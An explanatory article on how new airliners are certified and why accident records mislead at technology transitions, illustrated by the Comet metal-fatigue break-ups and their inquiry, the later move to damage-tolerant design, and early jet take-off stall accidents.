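# New failure modes at technology transitions in aviation, from the Comet to the 737 MAX

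## How a new airliner is judged safe before it has a record

Airliners have gone through two major changes in technology since the Second World War. In the 1950s, jets began to replace propeller aircraft on the main routes, flying higher and with greater pressure in their cabins. From 1988, starting with the Airbus A320, airliners adopted fly-by-wire, in which computers turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. Flying became much safer over these decades, but new kinds of accidents also appeared. The best known involved the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, which entered service in 1952, and the Boeing 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019.

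A failure mode is a way in which a system, or the people and the system together, can go wrong. A technology transition is a change in design or operation large enough that the old accident record no longer reflects the risk. Regulators must decide whether a new airliner is safe before it carries paying passengers. At a transition, the aircraft has no record of its own, and the records of its predecessors are a doubtful guide to its risk.

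### The type certificate

When a regulator judges a new airliner safe, it approves the design by issuing a type certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued them in the European Union since 2003. EASA's *Aircraft certification* explains that each agency also validates the other's approvals before a foreign design may enter service.

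A type certificate covers only the design, meaning the drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing processes. The factory, each aircraft, the airline and the pilots need separate approvals. Even so, the FAA mostly certifies an aircraft on the assumption that its pilots will have the skills today's licences require, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024).

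US law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The federal rules in eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* require the applicant to submit the design, test reports and computations. The FAA must then find that the aircraft meets the rules, or that other factors make up for any rule it does not meet, and that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe".

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the certification process into seven phases. After the first briefings, the agency sets the "certification basis", the rules that the particular design must satisfy. The manufacturer then plans which test, analysis, inspection or simulation will demonstrate compliance with each rule. It builds the aircraft and tests it on the ground and in the air, while the FAA inspects prototypes and oversees the flights. The FAA then issues the type certificate and, after that, the approval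 to manufacture in quantity. The certification basis generally consists of the rules in force on the day of application. An application for a large airliner stays open for five years, so an aircraft can enter service under rules that are already several years old.

When a design has a feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes a special condition, an extra safety rule for that feature. Electric motors are a current example. The US engine rules date from 1965 and deal with failures of fuel-burning engines, which lack the high-voltage hazards of an electric motor. Safran applied for approval of an electric motor in 2020, and the FAA released a proposed special condition for public comment in 2024. The procedure works only if someone notices that the feature is new in a way that matters for safety.

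A changed version of an existing aircraft usually needs no new type certificate. The manufacturer must apply for one only if the FAA finds the change in design, power, thrust or weight so extensive that nearly the whole investigation must be redone. Otherwise the FAA issues an amended type certificate, which extends the old approval to the new version.

Pilots have a parallel system based on type ratings, which are licence endorsements for one aircraft type. An FAA board compares a new version with the old and grades the difference in training from A, the lightest, to E. Under the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), versions on the same type certificate share a type rating if the difference is no greater than D. Two aircraft with separate certificates can also have a common rating. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, gives the example of the Boeing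 757 and 767, which are very different in size but have extremely similar systems and procedures. Pilots who move between such aircraft need only a course on the differences, and the FAA says it wants to encourage manufacturers to design for such similarity.

### Rules, tests and analysis

A type certificate is based on three kinds of evidence. One is the rulebook, much of which regulators wrote after accidents. After the centre fuel tank of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in 1996, the FAA issued a rule in 2001 requiring holders of type certificates for larger turbine-powered aircraft to review their fuel tanks for possible ignition sources. The rule covered designs certificated from 1958 onwards. Rules like this are good at preventing a known failure from happening again but do little to prevent one that has not yet occurred.

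The next kind of evidence comes from tests, which can reveal only what their designers thought to reproduce. To find out whether an engine will survive a bird strike, testers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and specialists still argue over the right species, number and speed. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) treats this as an example of what philosophers call the problem of relevance, which is that nobody can list every respect in which a test must resemble the real world. Tests are also far too short to show that a critical system is reliable enough. A common requirement is no more than one failure in a billion hours on average, and a single system would have to run without failure for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate that.

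Before a new airliner has a safety record, engineers estimate its safety by analysis, largely by multiplying probabilities. If one component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, two copies have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, provided the failures are independent. Some failures aren't. Birds fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely, and the true chance of losing both is higher than multiplication gives.

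Given this, Downer argues, nobody should be able to predict failure rates as low as regulators demand. Yet airliners have mostly been as reliable in service as the calculations predicted. He thinks this is because regulators really base their judgement on how earlier aircraft performed. New airliners differ so little from old ones that regulators can check that the changes do no harm and expect similar reliability. Manufacturers also study each accident and refine the design. This is one scholar's interpretation, and the agencies describe their work differently. If he is right, a technology transition deprives regulators of their most informative evidence and leaves them relying on tests and calculations, which are weaker evidence.

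### What an accident rate measures

The fatal accident rate is the number of fatal accidents per million flights. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026) records three fatal accidents in 35.2 million jet flights during 2025, a rate of about 0.09 per million. Flights are a better unit than miles because every flight, long or short, has one take-off and one landing. A flight cycle is one flight, during which the cabin is pressurised and depressurised once, and a fuselage ages more with cycles than with hours flown.

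The result depends a good deal on what the compiler counts. Airbus covers mainly Western-built jets with more than 40 seats, leaves out sabotage, terrorism and suicide, and treats an accident as "fatal" if it seriously injures someone, even if nobody dies. It also leaves out accidents that investigators have not yet classified, so its three fatal accidents do not include the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025. Adding that crash would raise the rate to 0.11. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in the same year, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. Part of the gap comes from turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines), which Airbus leaves out. IATA includes them, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026).

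Airbus's count of fatal accidents fell from four in 2024 to three in 2025, which lowered the rate from 0.12 to 0.09. With numbers this small, chance alone can easily move the count by two from one year to the next, so Airbus prefers ten-year averages for judging trends.

A small fleet makes the problem worse. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had a fatal accident rate of zero until July 2000, when one crashed after take-off from Paris. By Downer's figures it made only about 50,000 flights in total, so that one crash put its rate at 20 per million. The earlier clean record had been weak evidence of safety. As a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* flights without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. For 50,000 flights that is 60 per million. To demonstrate a rate of 0.1 per million, an aircraft type would need 30 million flights without a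 fatal accident, which is most of a year's traffic for all the airliners in Airbus's count.

### When the past stops being a guide

A rate describes what has happened. Using it as a forecast assumes that the aircraft, crews and operations will stay similar. Downer gives the example of US infantry rifles, whose reliability figures became much less useful in Vietnam because the climate was humid and soldiers' discipline had changed.

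If each flight independently has the same chance of failure, *p*, the chance of completing the next *t* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*t*. Past flights are evidence about future ones only if *p* stays the same. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as "a frozen system in an unchanging environment" and warns that updating the system or moving it to a new environment may violate this condition. One response is to discount the old evidence. For a driverless vehicle that has run safely in one setting and moves to another, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) counts only a weighted part of the earlier record towards the new safety claim.

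A process is non-stationary if its underlying failure rate or the kinds of failure it produces change over time. To see the trouble this causes, suppose the world's airlines make 10 million flights a year with two fleets. The propeller aircraft have one fatal accident per million flights, always because a crew flies into high ground in cloud. The jets have three per million, always because a part cracks.

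| Fleet | Flights, year 1 | Fatal accidents, year 1 | Flights, year 6 | Fatal accidents, year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller aircraft | 9 million | 9 | 2 million | 2 |
| Jets | 1 million | 3 | 8 million | 24 |
| Both together | 10 million | 12 | 10 million | 26 |

The pooled accident rate in year 1 is 1.2 per million, so an analyst who relies on it will forecast 12 accidents for year 6. There are 26, although neither fleet has become more dangerous. The pooled record is also a poor guide to causes. Three quarters of the accidents in year 1 are collisions with high ground, so the industry sensibly spends its money on terrain warnings, but by year 6 cracked parts cause 24 of the 26 accidents.

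Separate figures for each fleet would have prevented that mistake, but they would not help if the cracks took five years to grow. The jets would then have no accidents in year 1, and both the pooled figure and the jets' own figure would understate the risk.

Real forecasts use the same arithmetic. The newest group of jets made 59 per cent of all flights in 2025 and has the lowest accident rate, so Airbus expects the overall rate to keep falling as their share grows. This is reasonable as long as the accident rate for those jets holds steady as they age and pass to new airlines and crews.

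### Four generations of jet

Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations, according to what was new in the cockpit and the flight controls.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early automatic flight systems | Comet, Boeing 707, DC-8 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | Boeing 727, first Boeing 737s and 747s, DC-10 |
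| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | Boeing 757 and 767, later 737s including the MAX |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | Airbus A320 and A350, Boeing 777 and 787 |

Envelope protection is software that stops the pilot from exceeding limits such as the angle at which the wing stalls (loses lift because the air no longer follows its upper surface). An aircraft's generation is a poor guide to its age. The 737 MAX entered service 29 years after the A320 but belongs to an earlier generation, generation 3. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of generation 4 flights in 2025. The scheme classifies aircraft by their cockpits and controls, so a new fuselage material does not start a new generation.

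The novelty of each step is debatable. Downer points out that manufacturers adopted fly-by-wire and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, and he does not regard either as untried. But he also acknowledges research in which many aviation engineers called the move to composites radical.

### Changes that defeat extrapolation

The National Academies use a stricter test of novelty, calling a change "transformative" if its effect on safety and risk "cannot be extrapolated from current data and analysis methods". Their examples include air taxis, new kinds of propulsion, and aircraft so automated that the pilot supervises from the ground. The definition depends on what analysts can infer from existing evidence, so a few lines of software might qualify when a larger, more conspicuous change would not. Applying it in advance takes judgement, because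 analysts have only the old data to help them decide whether those data still apply.

Accidents at technology transitions differ in how much anyone could have known beforehand. Some would come from a physical effect that nobody has yet described, so no rule or test addresses it, and only research or an accident can reveal it.

In other cases engineers know about a hazard and have theories and tests for it, but they misjudge its size, location or timing because the new aircraft operates under different conditions. Engineers knew about metal fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated loads, before the Comet flew, for example. A better test, or a more sceptical reading of an existing one, might find such a problem in time. Downer uses the term "epistemic accident" for any failure caused by a mistaken belief hidden in the tests and calculations, so the term covers both misjudged and unknown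 hazards.

The remaining possibility is a new interaction between people and machine. Every component may work as designed while the crew misreads what the automation is doing or faces a task they were not trained for. Even thorough component tests will not reveal this, but trials with ordinary airline pilots who do not know what is about to happen might. An accident can also combine these causes, as when engineers misjudge a familiar hazard because they expect too much of the crew.

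## Metal fatigue in the Comet, 1949 to 1978

The British manufacturer de Havilland began designing the Comet in September 1946. It had built only military aircraft during the war, including jet fighters, and wanted to use that experience to build an airliner more advanced than the propeller airliners of the day. The prototype first flew on 27 July 1949, and the state airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), began scheduled passenger service with the Comet on 2 May 1952. Within two years three Comets had broken up in the air, at least one because metal fatigue had burst its cabin. The fullest account is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), by the judge Lord Cohen and three technical assessors.

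### A thin skin at 35,000 feet

Jet engines work more efficiently at high altitude, so the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as existing airliners. To let passengers breathe normally, its air system kept the cabin at the pressure found at about 8,000 feet. The pressure inside was therefore 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) higher than outside, a difference about 50 per cent greater than usual. *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (Withey, 2019) points out that the engines were also weak by today's standards, and the designers made the airframe as light as they could. The aluminium skin was 0.028 inches (0.7 mm) thick over most of the fuselage.

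Stress is the force on a piece of metal divided by the area that carries it. In a plain cylinder, the stress around the skin equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. The Comet's fuselage was 10 feet 3 inches across, a radius of 61.5 inches. With a pressure of 8.25 psi and a skin 0.028 inches thick, the formula gives about 18,000 psi. Windows and hatches raise the stress, especially at their corners, because the skin around an opening must also carry the load that the missing metal would have carried.

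Engineers had studied metal fatigue for more than a century. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* dates the first published article on it to 1837, and railway axles were failing from fatigue soon afterwards. Repeated loads can crack a part that would hold a much larger steady load. The closer the stress is to the level that would break the part at once, the fewer repetitions the part survives. Steel can survive unlimited repetitions of a low enough load, but aluminium alloys generally cannot.

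Most of this experience came from engines and other machinery, where parts failed at low stress after many thousands or millions of cycles. Failure at high stress after a few thousand cycles was rare because hardly anyone designed parts to work at such high stress. Aircraft designers had turned their attention to wings. Between 1949 and 1951 they learned that gusts were cracking the wings of some transport aircraft unexpectedly early, and de Havilland tested the Comet's wing for this. The cabin seemed much less likely to fail from fatigue, since it goes through only one main pressure cycle per flight, while a wing may meet many gusts.

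### What de Havilland tested

British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation, and twice its working pressure without breaking. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times the working pressure and tested it to twice. For these tests it built two fuselage sections, 26 and 24 feet long. It pressurised the front section about 30 times to between the working pressure and double that, and another 2,000 times to slightly above the working pressure.

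The company expected the overpressure test to cover fatigue as well. It reasoned that a cabin undamaged by double pressure was strong enough to withstand the working pressure for the life of the aircraft, about 10,000 flights or ten years. The Air Registration Board, which set Britain's airworthiness requirements, agreed. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, British rules already required in 1948 that disastrous fatigue failure be "extremely remote". However, they did not yet require repeated loading tests to demonstrate this for pressure cabins.

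Doubts about the reasoning arose in mid-1952, after the Comet had entered service. In June 1953 the Board proposed a test of 15,000 cycles at one and a quarter times the working pressure, with the extra quarter to allow for differences between cabins of the same design. In July De Havilland began pressurising its front test section about 16,000 more times, but only to roughly the working pressure. By September the section had withstood 18,000 cycles, apparently counting the earlier 2,000. Then the skin failed from fatigue at the corner of a window.

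In July no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and the test section had lasted well beyond the intended 10,000. The margin seemed ample to de Havilland.

### Calcutta, Elba and Naples

A Comet broke up in flight for the first time on 2 May 1953. The type's earlier takeoff accidents had been a matter of handling. G-ALYV was climbing out of Calcutta through a violent thunderstorm, and all 43 people aboard died. An Indian court concluded that the airframe had failed from overstress, caused either by severe gusts or by the pilot's use of the controls in the storm. It also asked for a closer study of the wreckage to find which part had failed first. In part of its account, the FAA counts Calcutta among the fatigue accidents, but it acknowledges that the official cause has never changed. Cohen saw no sufficient reason to doubt the Indian finding.

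On 10 January 1954 G-ALYP left Rome for London with 35 people aboard. About 20 minutes later, as it approached 27,000 feet, a radio message from the crew stopped mid-sentence, and the aircraft fell into the sea off Elba. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights. Two months earlier, after a door repair, its fuselage had held a test pressure of 11 psi, a third above normal.

BOAC suspended its Comet services, and a committee led by one of its managers, Charles Abell, considered the possible causes, which included flutter (a dangerous vibration of the control surfaces), gusts, faults in the flying controls, fatigue, a burst cabin and engine fire. The committee thought fire the most likely. Its main concern about fatigue was the wing, because a prototype's wing had cracked under test after the equivalent of 6,700 flying hours. It also considered defective window panels, but had no reason to suspect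 the main structure of the cabin. De Havilland's designers still believed that the 18,000 cycles had shown it to be sound.

The committee ordered many modifications. Mechanics fitted steel plate around the turbines, although this type of engine had no record of a blade failure. Lord Brabazon, the chairman of the Air Registration Board, wrote that the changes would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause". The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, conceded that nobody had found the cause and that the crashes near Elba and Calcutta might have had the same one, but it saw no justification for restricting the aircraft.

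Flights resumed on 23 March 1954. By then the Royal Navy, searching with underwater television cameras, had raised the engines and the centre of the wing, but not the front of the cabin.

Sixteen days later, on 8 April, G-ALYY disappeared near Naples on its way from Rome to Cairo, with 21 people aboard. South African Airways was operating it under charter from BOAC. The aircraft was near the top of its climb to 35,000 feet and had made 900 pressurised flights. Its fuselage had also withstood a pressure of 11 psi in February. The wreck lay more than 3,000 feet down, too deep to recover. BOAC stopped all Comet flights again, and the government withdrew the type's certificate of airworthiness four days later.

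### The tank at Farnborough

The government gave the investigation to Sir Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), its research centre at Farnborough. Two Comets had now failed at about the same stage of flight, and the modifications had made many other explanations unlikely. On 18 April Hall decided to test a whole cabin under repeated pressure, as one of several lines of inquiry.

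Engineers enclosed the fuselage of G-ALYU, a BOAC Comet that had made 1,230 pressurised flights, in a tank and filled both with water. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin that bursts under water pressure releases little energy, and engineers can find where the tear began and repair it. A burst under air pressure would have been equivalent to a 500 lb bomb. The water outside the cabin also kept the weight of the water inside from distorting it. Pumps raised and released the pressure while hydraulic rams bent the wings to imitate gusts. Withey notes that the rig compressed a two-hour flight into five minutes. After about every 1,000 simulated flights, the engineers raised the pressure to 11 psi.

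In June 1954 the cabin burst after the equivalent of 1,830 more flights, making 3,060 in all. The split began at the corner of an escape-hatch window. Discolouration on the broken metal showed that a fatigue crack had existed for several cycles. The cabin burst during one of the 11 psi tests, but the investigators thought a few more normal cycles would also have burst it. P. B. Walker, the RAE's head of structures, estimated that 3,060 flights in the tank were equivalent to about 2,500 in service, because the rig left out engine vibration and the loads of takeoff and landing.

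The engineers then repaired the cabin and attached strain gauges, which measure how much metal stretches, near the window corners. They estimated from the readings that cabin pressure alone produced a stress of 43,000 psi at the edge of the opening. Other flight loads raised it to 45,700 psi, or 70 per cent of the stress at which the alloy breaks.

De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 psi, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin, which can hide the peak stress where fatigue cracks start. The RAE's figure was a peak at one point, partly extrapolated from nearby gauges. Cohen's assessors thought a direct comparison misleading, but they agreed that the stress at the edge was far higher than de Havilland had suspected.

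The tank test showed that fatigue could burst a Comet's cabin early in its life, and the wreckage showed that this had happened at Elba. Pieces of the cabin had left paint marks and scratches on the wings, in a pattern that was possible only if the wings were still whole when the pieces hit them. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two openings for the aerials of the automatic direction finder, a radio navigation aid. Experts found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near a corner of the rear opening, and Cohen concluded that the failure had probably started there.

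### Why the earlier test misled

De Havilland's test section had lasted about six times as long as the cabin in the tank. Hall suggested that the earlier overpressure tests had prolonged the section's life.

At double pressure, the metal at the window corners stretched permanently, while most of the skin around it remained elastic. As the pressure fell, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal, leaving it in compression. Each later pressurisation had to overcome that compression before it could pull on the corner and make a fatigue crack grow.

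A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. If the stress at a corner was 43,000 psi at working pressure, doubling the pressure should have raised it to 86,000 psi. But the alloy could begin to stretch permanently at about 45,000 psi, according to the specification reprinted in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962). If the stress rose no further than 45,000 psi, then fell by the full 86,000 psi when the pressure was released, the corner would be left with 41,000 psi of compression. The next normal flight would bring it to only 2,000 psi of tension. Metal hardens as it stretches, so the true benefit would have been smaller.

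De Havilland doubted the RAE's stress figure of 43,000 psi because doubling it gives a stress about 30 per cent above the alloy's breaking point, and the test section had not broken. The assessors replied that the calculation ignored the metal's ability to stretch.

Cohen accepted the overload as at least a partial explanation, though he had no direct proof. Unlike a real cabin, the test section also had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, and nobody could work out what effect this had. De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, told the inquiry that he had known an overload might lengthen the specimen's life but had thought the margin large enough to cover it.

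### One design, many lifetimes

Cabins built to the same drawings last for different lengths of time because sheet metal varies slightly in thickness and no two rivet holes are quite alike. Engineers call this spread of lifetimes scatter. Experience suggested that, at high stress, the longest-lived of a set of nominally identical structures would last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived.

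| Comet cabin | Pressurised flights and test cycles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| G-ALYY | 900 | Lost near Naples, possibly from fatigue |
| G-ALYP | 1,290 | Lost off Elba from fatigue |
| G-ALYU | 3,060 | Burst in the RAE's tank |
| G-ALYR | 6,042 | Close to bursting in a later tank test with pressure loads only |
| De Havilland's test section | About 18,000 | Failed after its earlier overload |

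The highest of the figures for Naples, Elba and the first tank test is just over three times the lowest, well within the expected range. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was still not entirely satisfied. He thought two aircraft were unlikely to fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a fair average life. But a single test cannot show whether the specimen was weak, typical or strong, and Tye could suggest no other cause. He accepted that fatigue would become the most probable explanation if investigators confidently eliminated every alternative, and Cohen adopted this reasoning.

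Scatter in fatigue life would undermine the 1953 result even if the test section had not been overloaded. If that section happened to be the strongest of its kind, a nine-to-one range would mean the weakest cabin failed at 2,000 flights, a fifth of the intended life. The same calculation for the cabin that burst at 3,060 flights puts the weakest at 340.

The RAE later tested another Comet, G-ALYR, under cabin pressure alone. Atkinson and colleagues found the first crack after 5,248 cycles, and by 6,042 it was about to spread rapidly. G-ALYR lasted roughly twice as long as G-ALYU, whose cracks had grown about four times as fast. The comparison is weak because it involves only two aircraft, but it suggests that testing a structure under simplified loads makes it look more durable than it is.

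Withey later estimated the life of the Elba aircraft using a law of crack growth that engineers did not have until 1963. His version is d*a*/d*N* = *A*(Δσ√(π*a*))^5, where *a* is the length of the crack, *N* the number of cycles, Δσ the change in stress during each cycle and *A* a constant that he fitted to the RAE's data. Microscope images of a replica of the fracture showed a defect of about 1.5 mm at the bolt hole. He calculated that a crack would grow from that size to the final length of 165 mm in 1,272 flights, compared with the aircraft's actual life of 1,290.

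The close match overstates the method's accuracy. Withey used a calculated skin stress of about 18,600 psi, although the RAE had measured only about 10,000 psi in the general skin, and the formula raises stress to the fifth power. But the calculation does show how scatter can arise. With a starting defect half as long, it gives about 3,600 flights, so a flaw too small for an inspector to notice could make the difference between an early failure and a late one.

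### The verdict

Cohen's Court of Inquiry sat in October and November 1954. It found that fatigue had caused the structural failure of the pressure cabin at Elba. For Naples, it said only that the same cause was "at least possible", given the missing wreckage and the similar circumstances.

The Court blamed nobody. De Havilland had exceeded the requirements of every country, and it had followed good engineering practice for the time by relying on tests over detailed stress calculations. The Board's experts had shared the company's belief that a static test would guard against fatigue. During the manufacture of G-ALYP, workers had found small cracks in the plates around the roof openings and had drilled holes at the ends of the cracks to stop them spreading. That was a normal repair and would have been appropriate if the stress had been as low as the designers believed. Cohen also did not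 criticise the return to service in March. Regulators did not ground a whole type after one unexplained accident, and experts had dealt with every danger they recognised.

This defence depends on what was known at the time, and some of the missing knowledge could have been obtained. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report notes that methods for calculating the stress in a pressure cabin already existed and that designers could use them more widely. It also recommends strain gauges, which the RAE had just used to find the problem. De Havilland had identified fatigue as a hazard and tested for it, but the specimen was unsuitable, and its long life in the test discouraged further checks.

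### The square-window story

According to Aerossurance, the failure at Elba began at a roof opening for an aerial, the one in the tank began at an escape hatch, and the origin of the one at Naples is unknown. Neither known origin was a passenger window, though the popular account blames the crashes on square ones. The passenger windows were 16.6 inches wide and 14 inches high, with corners rounded to a radius of 3 inches.

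The story is partly true, because tight corners did concentrate the stress. De Havilland's own specimen failed at a window corner. In G-ALYR, the first cracks appeared at passenger windows, where the average stress at the corners was about 20 per cent higher than at the escape hatches. But all these cracks started at rivet holes, not at the edge of the window. G-ALYR's roof openings had not cracked after 11,319 cycles, although G-ALYP had failed there after 1,290 flights. This difference suggests that the defect at G-ALYP's bolt hole was important.

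Rounder windows alone did not prevent fatigue cracks. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows cracks that began at rivet holes during tests on a later model with rounded windows. A. J. Murphy, a metallurgist who gave evidence to Cohen, thought the main remedy was to lower the general stress in the skin so that it could tolerate small flaws. De Havilland accordingly chose thicker skin for future Comets and also redesigned the openings. The Comet 4 entered airline service in October 1958.

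### From safe life to damage tolerance

The rules on testing changed first. During the inquiry, the Air Registration Board announced that manufacturers of certain new types would have to provide at least two airframes, one for static tests and one for fatigue tests. The minister told Parliament that he accepted all of Cohen's recommendations and confirmed that future pressurised aircraft would generally need a tank test (Hansard, 1955). From July 1956 the British rules closed the loophole in the 1953 test by requiring a fatigue test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work".

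Design philosophy also changed. The Comet was a "safe-life" design, meaning that engineers estimated how long a part would last without significant cracking and planned to repair or replace it by then. By the late 1950s manufacturers were turning to "fail-safe" structures, in which other parts can carry the load if one breaks, giving inspectors time to find the damage. The Boeing 707 was an early example. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) explains that the Comet's shell could have survived a long crack midway between the slots cut in its frames, but not one along the line of the slots. Stopping that crack would have required straps across the line.

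Fail-safe design depends on finding cracks in time, and the RAE's later test had shown how hard that could be. By the time a crack in G-ALYR was a quarter of an inch long, about 90 per cent of its life had gone. The engineers had also stripped the paint and knew where to look, which made the crack easier to find.

The US Air Force went further after an F-111 with only 107 hours on its airframe lost a wing in 1969 because of a manufacturing flaw that inspectors had missed. Standards it issued in 1974 and 1975 required designers to assume that a new structure already contained cracks, and to show that the cracks would not grow to a dangerous size before inspectors had a chance to find them. Engineers call this approach "damage tolerance". For some structures, the assumed flaw at a fastener hole was 1.27 mm, close to the size of the defect that Withey later measured on the Elba Comet.

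A civil accident soon exposed the same weakness in fail-safe airliners. On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter of the British airline Dan-Air lost its right tailplane just before landing at Lusaka in Zambia. The aircraft had made 16,723 landings and flown 47,621 hours, within its design goal of 60,000 hours. A fatigue crack had grown from a fastener hole in the upper part of the rear spar, the tailplane's main rear beam. Boeing had designed the spar to be fail-safe, with several linked pieces. But engineers expected cracks at the spar's attachment fittings and directed inspections there.

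The recommended tailplane inspection took less than half an hour. Checks of other 707s after the accident showed that a visual inspection would not reveal a partial break in the spar's upper piece. A complete break was visible, but the rest of the spar could not hold long enough for anyone to find it. As Wanhill and colleagues conclude, a fail-safe concept does not make a structure fail-safe unless inspectors can detect the damage.

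Boeing had also changed the tailplane for this heavier version of the 707, replacing aluminium with stainless steel in much of the top skin to make it stiffer. The rules of the time did not require a new full-scale fatigue test. When engineers ran one after the accident, it reproduced the failure.

In 1978 the FAA made damage tolerance part of its rules for new large airliners. Manufacturers had to work out how cracks would grow and schedule inspections to catch them before they weakened the structure too much. Safe-life limits remained for parts such as landing gear, where designers could not make damage tolerance work.

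## How the first jets handled differently, 1952 to 1966

Before metal fatigue broke up a Comet off Elba, the type had had two serious accidents on the runway. In each, the captain raised the nose too far during take-off and the aircraft failed to gain speed. Over the next 13 years, crews lost other jets to Dutch roll (a combined swing and roll), deep stalls, dives from high altitude and steep descents with the engines idling. The accident records of propeller airliners gave little warning of these failures, but military pilots, test pilots or wind-tunnel researchers had met most of the hazards before airline passengers did.

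### Habits from propeller aircraft

The propellers on a piston-engine airliner blow air back over the wings. When the pilot opens the throttles, the engines respond almost immediately, and the wings gain lift before the aircraft speeds up. A pilot who is too low or too slow can therefore recover quickly by adding power. A jet engine blows no air over the wing, and it takes several seconds to spin up from idle.

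Jets also flew faster, so designers swept the wings back to delay the sharp rise in drag as the airflow nears the speed of sound. At a given angle to the airflow, a swept wing produces less lift than a straight one, so the aircraft flies more nose-high at low speed, and its drag climbs steeply as it slows. On some later jets, designers moved the engines to the rear of the fuselage and the tailplane to the top of the fin, which changed how the aircraft behaved after a stall.

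Rule writers habitually set take-off speeds by adding a margin to the speed at which the wing stalls in flight. That margin protects an aircraft only if its crew cannot stall the wing while the wheels are still on the runway.

### The ground stall

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. On the runway the air comes from straight ahead, so each degree the pilot raises the nose adds a degree to the angle of attack.

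On 26 October 1952 the BOAC Comet G-ALYZ began its take-off from Rome for Cairo in darkness and rain. The captain, Harry Foote, lifted the nose wheel at about 80 knots and pulled the aircraft off the ground at 112 knots. The left wing dropped, the airframe shuddered and the Comet sank back onto its wheels. Foote thought the engines had lost thrust and was closing the throttles when the undercarriage struck a mound of earth. The aircraft slid 270 yards and stopped just short of the boundary fence. Fuel poured from its tanks but did not catch fire, and only two passengers were hurt, both slightly.

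The engines had in fact given full power throughout. Marks from the tail bumper ran along the last 650 yards of the runway, according to a summary of the official findings in Aviation Safety Digest (1953), an Australian publication. De Havilland's tests showed that the Comet took off well with its fuselage 6 degrees nose-up, but at 9 degrees the wing partly stalled and the extra drag held the aircraft back. The investigators attributed the accident to the captain's error of judgement.

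Four months later, on 3 March 1953, a Canadian Pacific Comet on its delivery flight tried to take off from Karachi at night, at the maximum weight for the conditions. Witnesses saw it run almost the whole length of the runway with its nose unusually high. The pilot lowered the nose at the end, and the aircraft was just leaving the ground when a wheel hit a culvert beyond the airfield. All 11 people aboard died in what was the first fatal accident to a passenger jet.

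There were good reasons to blame the pilots. BOAC's training manual instructed crews to raise the nose only until the nose wheel stopped rumbling, and warned that raising it too far would spoil the acceleration. Foote did not check his airspeed indicator when he felt the aircraft failing to accelerate. De Havilland's test pilot John Cunningham had briefed the Karachi captain on the Rome accident. But neither pilot at Karachi had ever taken off in a Comet at night or with a heavy load, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Runway excursion Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1A CF-CUN*.

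Peter Duffey, a first officer who had helped fly G-ALYZ from London to Rome that day, thought the verdict unfair. In Flight Safety Australia's *Reprise*, he points out that the Comet's artificial horizon had no pitch markings and that the pilots lost sight of the real horizon once the nose came up. Hydraulic power moved the control surfaces, and the pilot felt only a 20-pound spring force on the control column at any speed, so he could pull too far without feeling it. Duffey was defending a colleague almost 70 years later, but others had made part of his case at the time. The FAA records that the Indian court investigating the Calcutta crash recommended giving the Comet's controls more "feel". A commentary on the Karachi crash in the October 1953 *Aviation Safety Digest* accepted that both captains had erred but questioned whether the aircraft let pilots reach a dangerous attitude too easily.

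The remedies support the wider explanation. BOAC at first ordered crews to allow an extra 1,000 feet of runway and to keep the nose wheels down until the aircraft reached a safe climbing speed. De Havilland then gave the wing a drooped leading edge, which helps air follow the upper surface at larger angles. It tested the new shape on the prototype, using wooden frames and wood screws, and found that it reduced cruising speed only slightly. The later Comet 4 had controls that grew stiffer as the aircraft flew faster.

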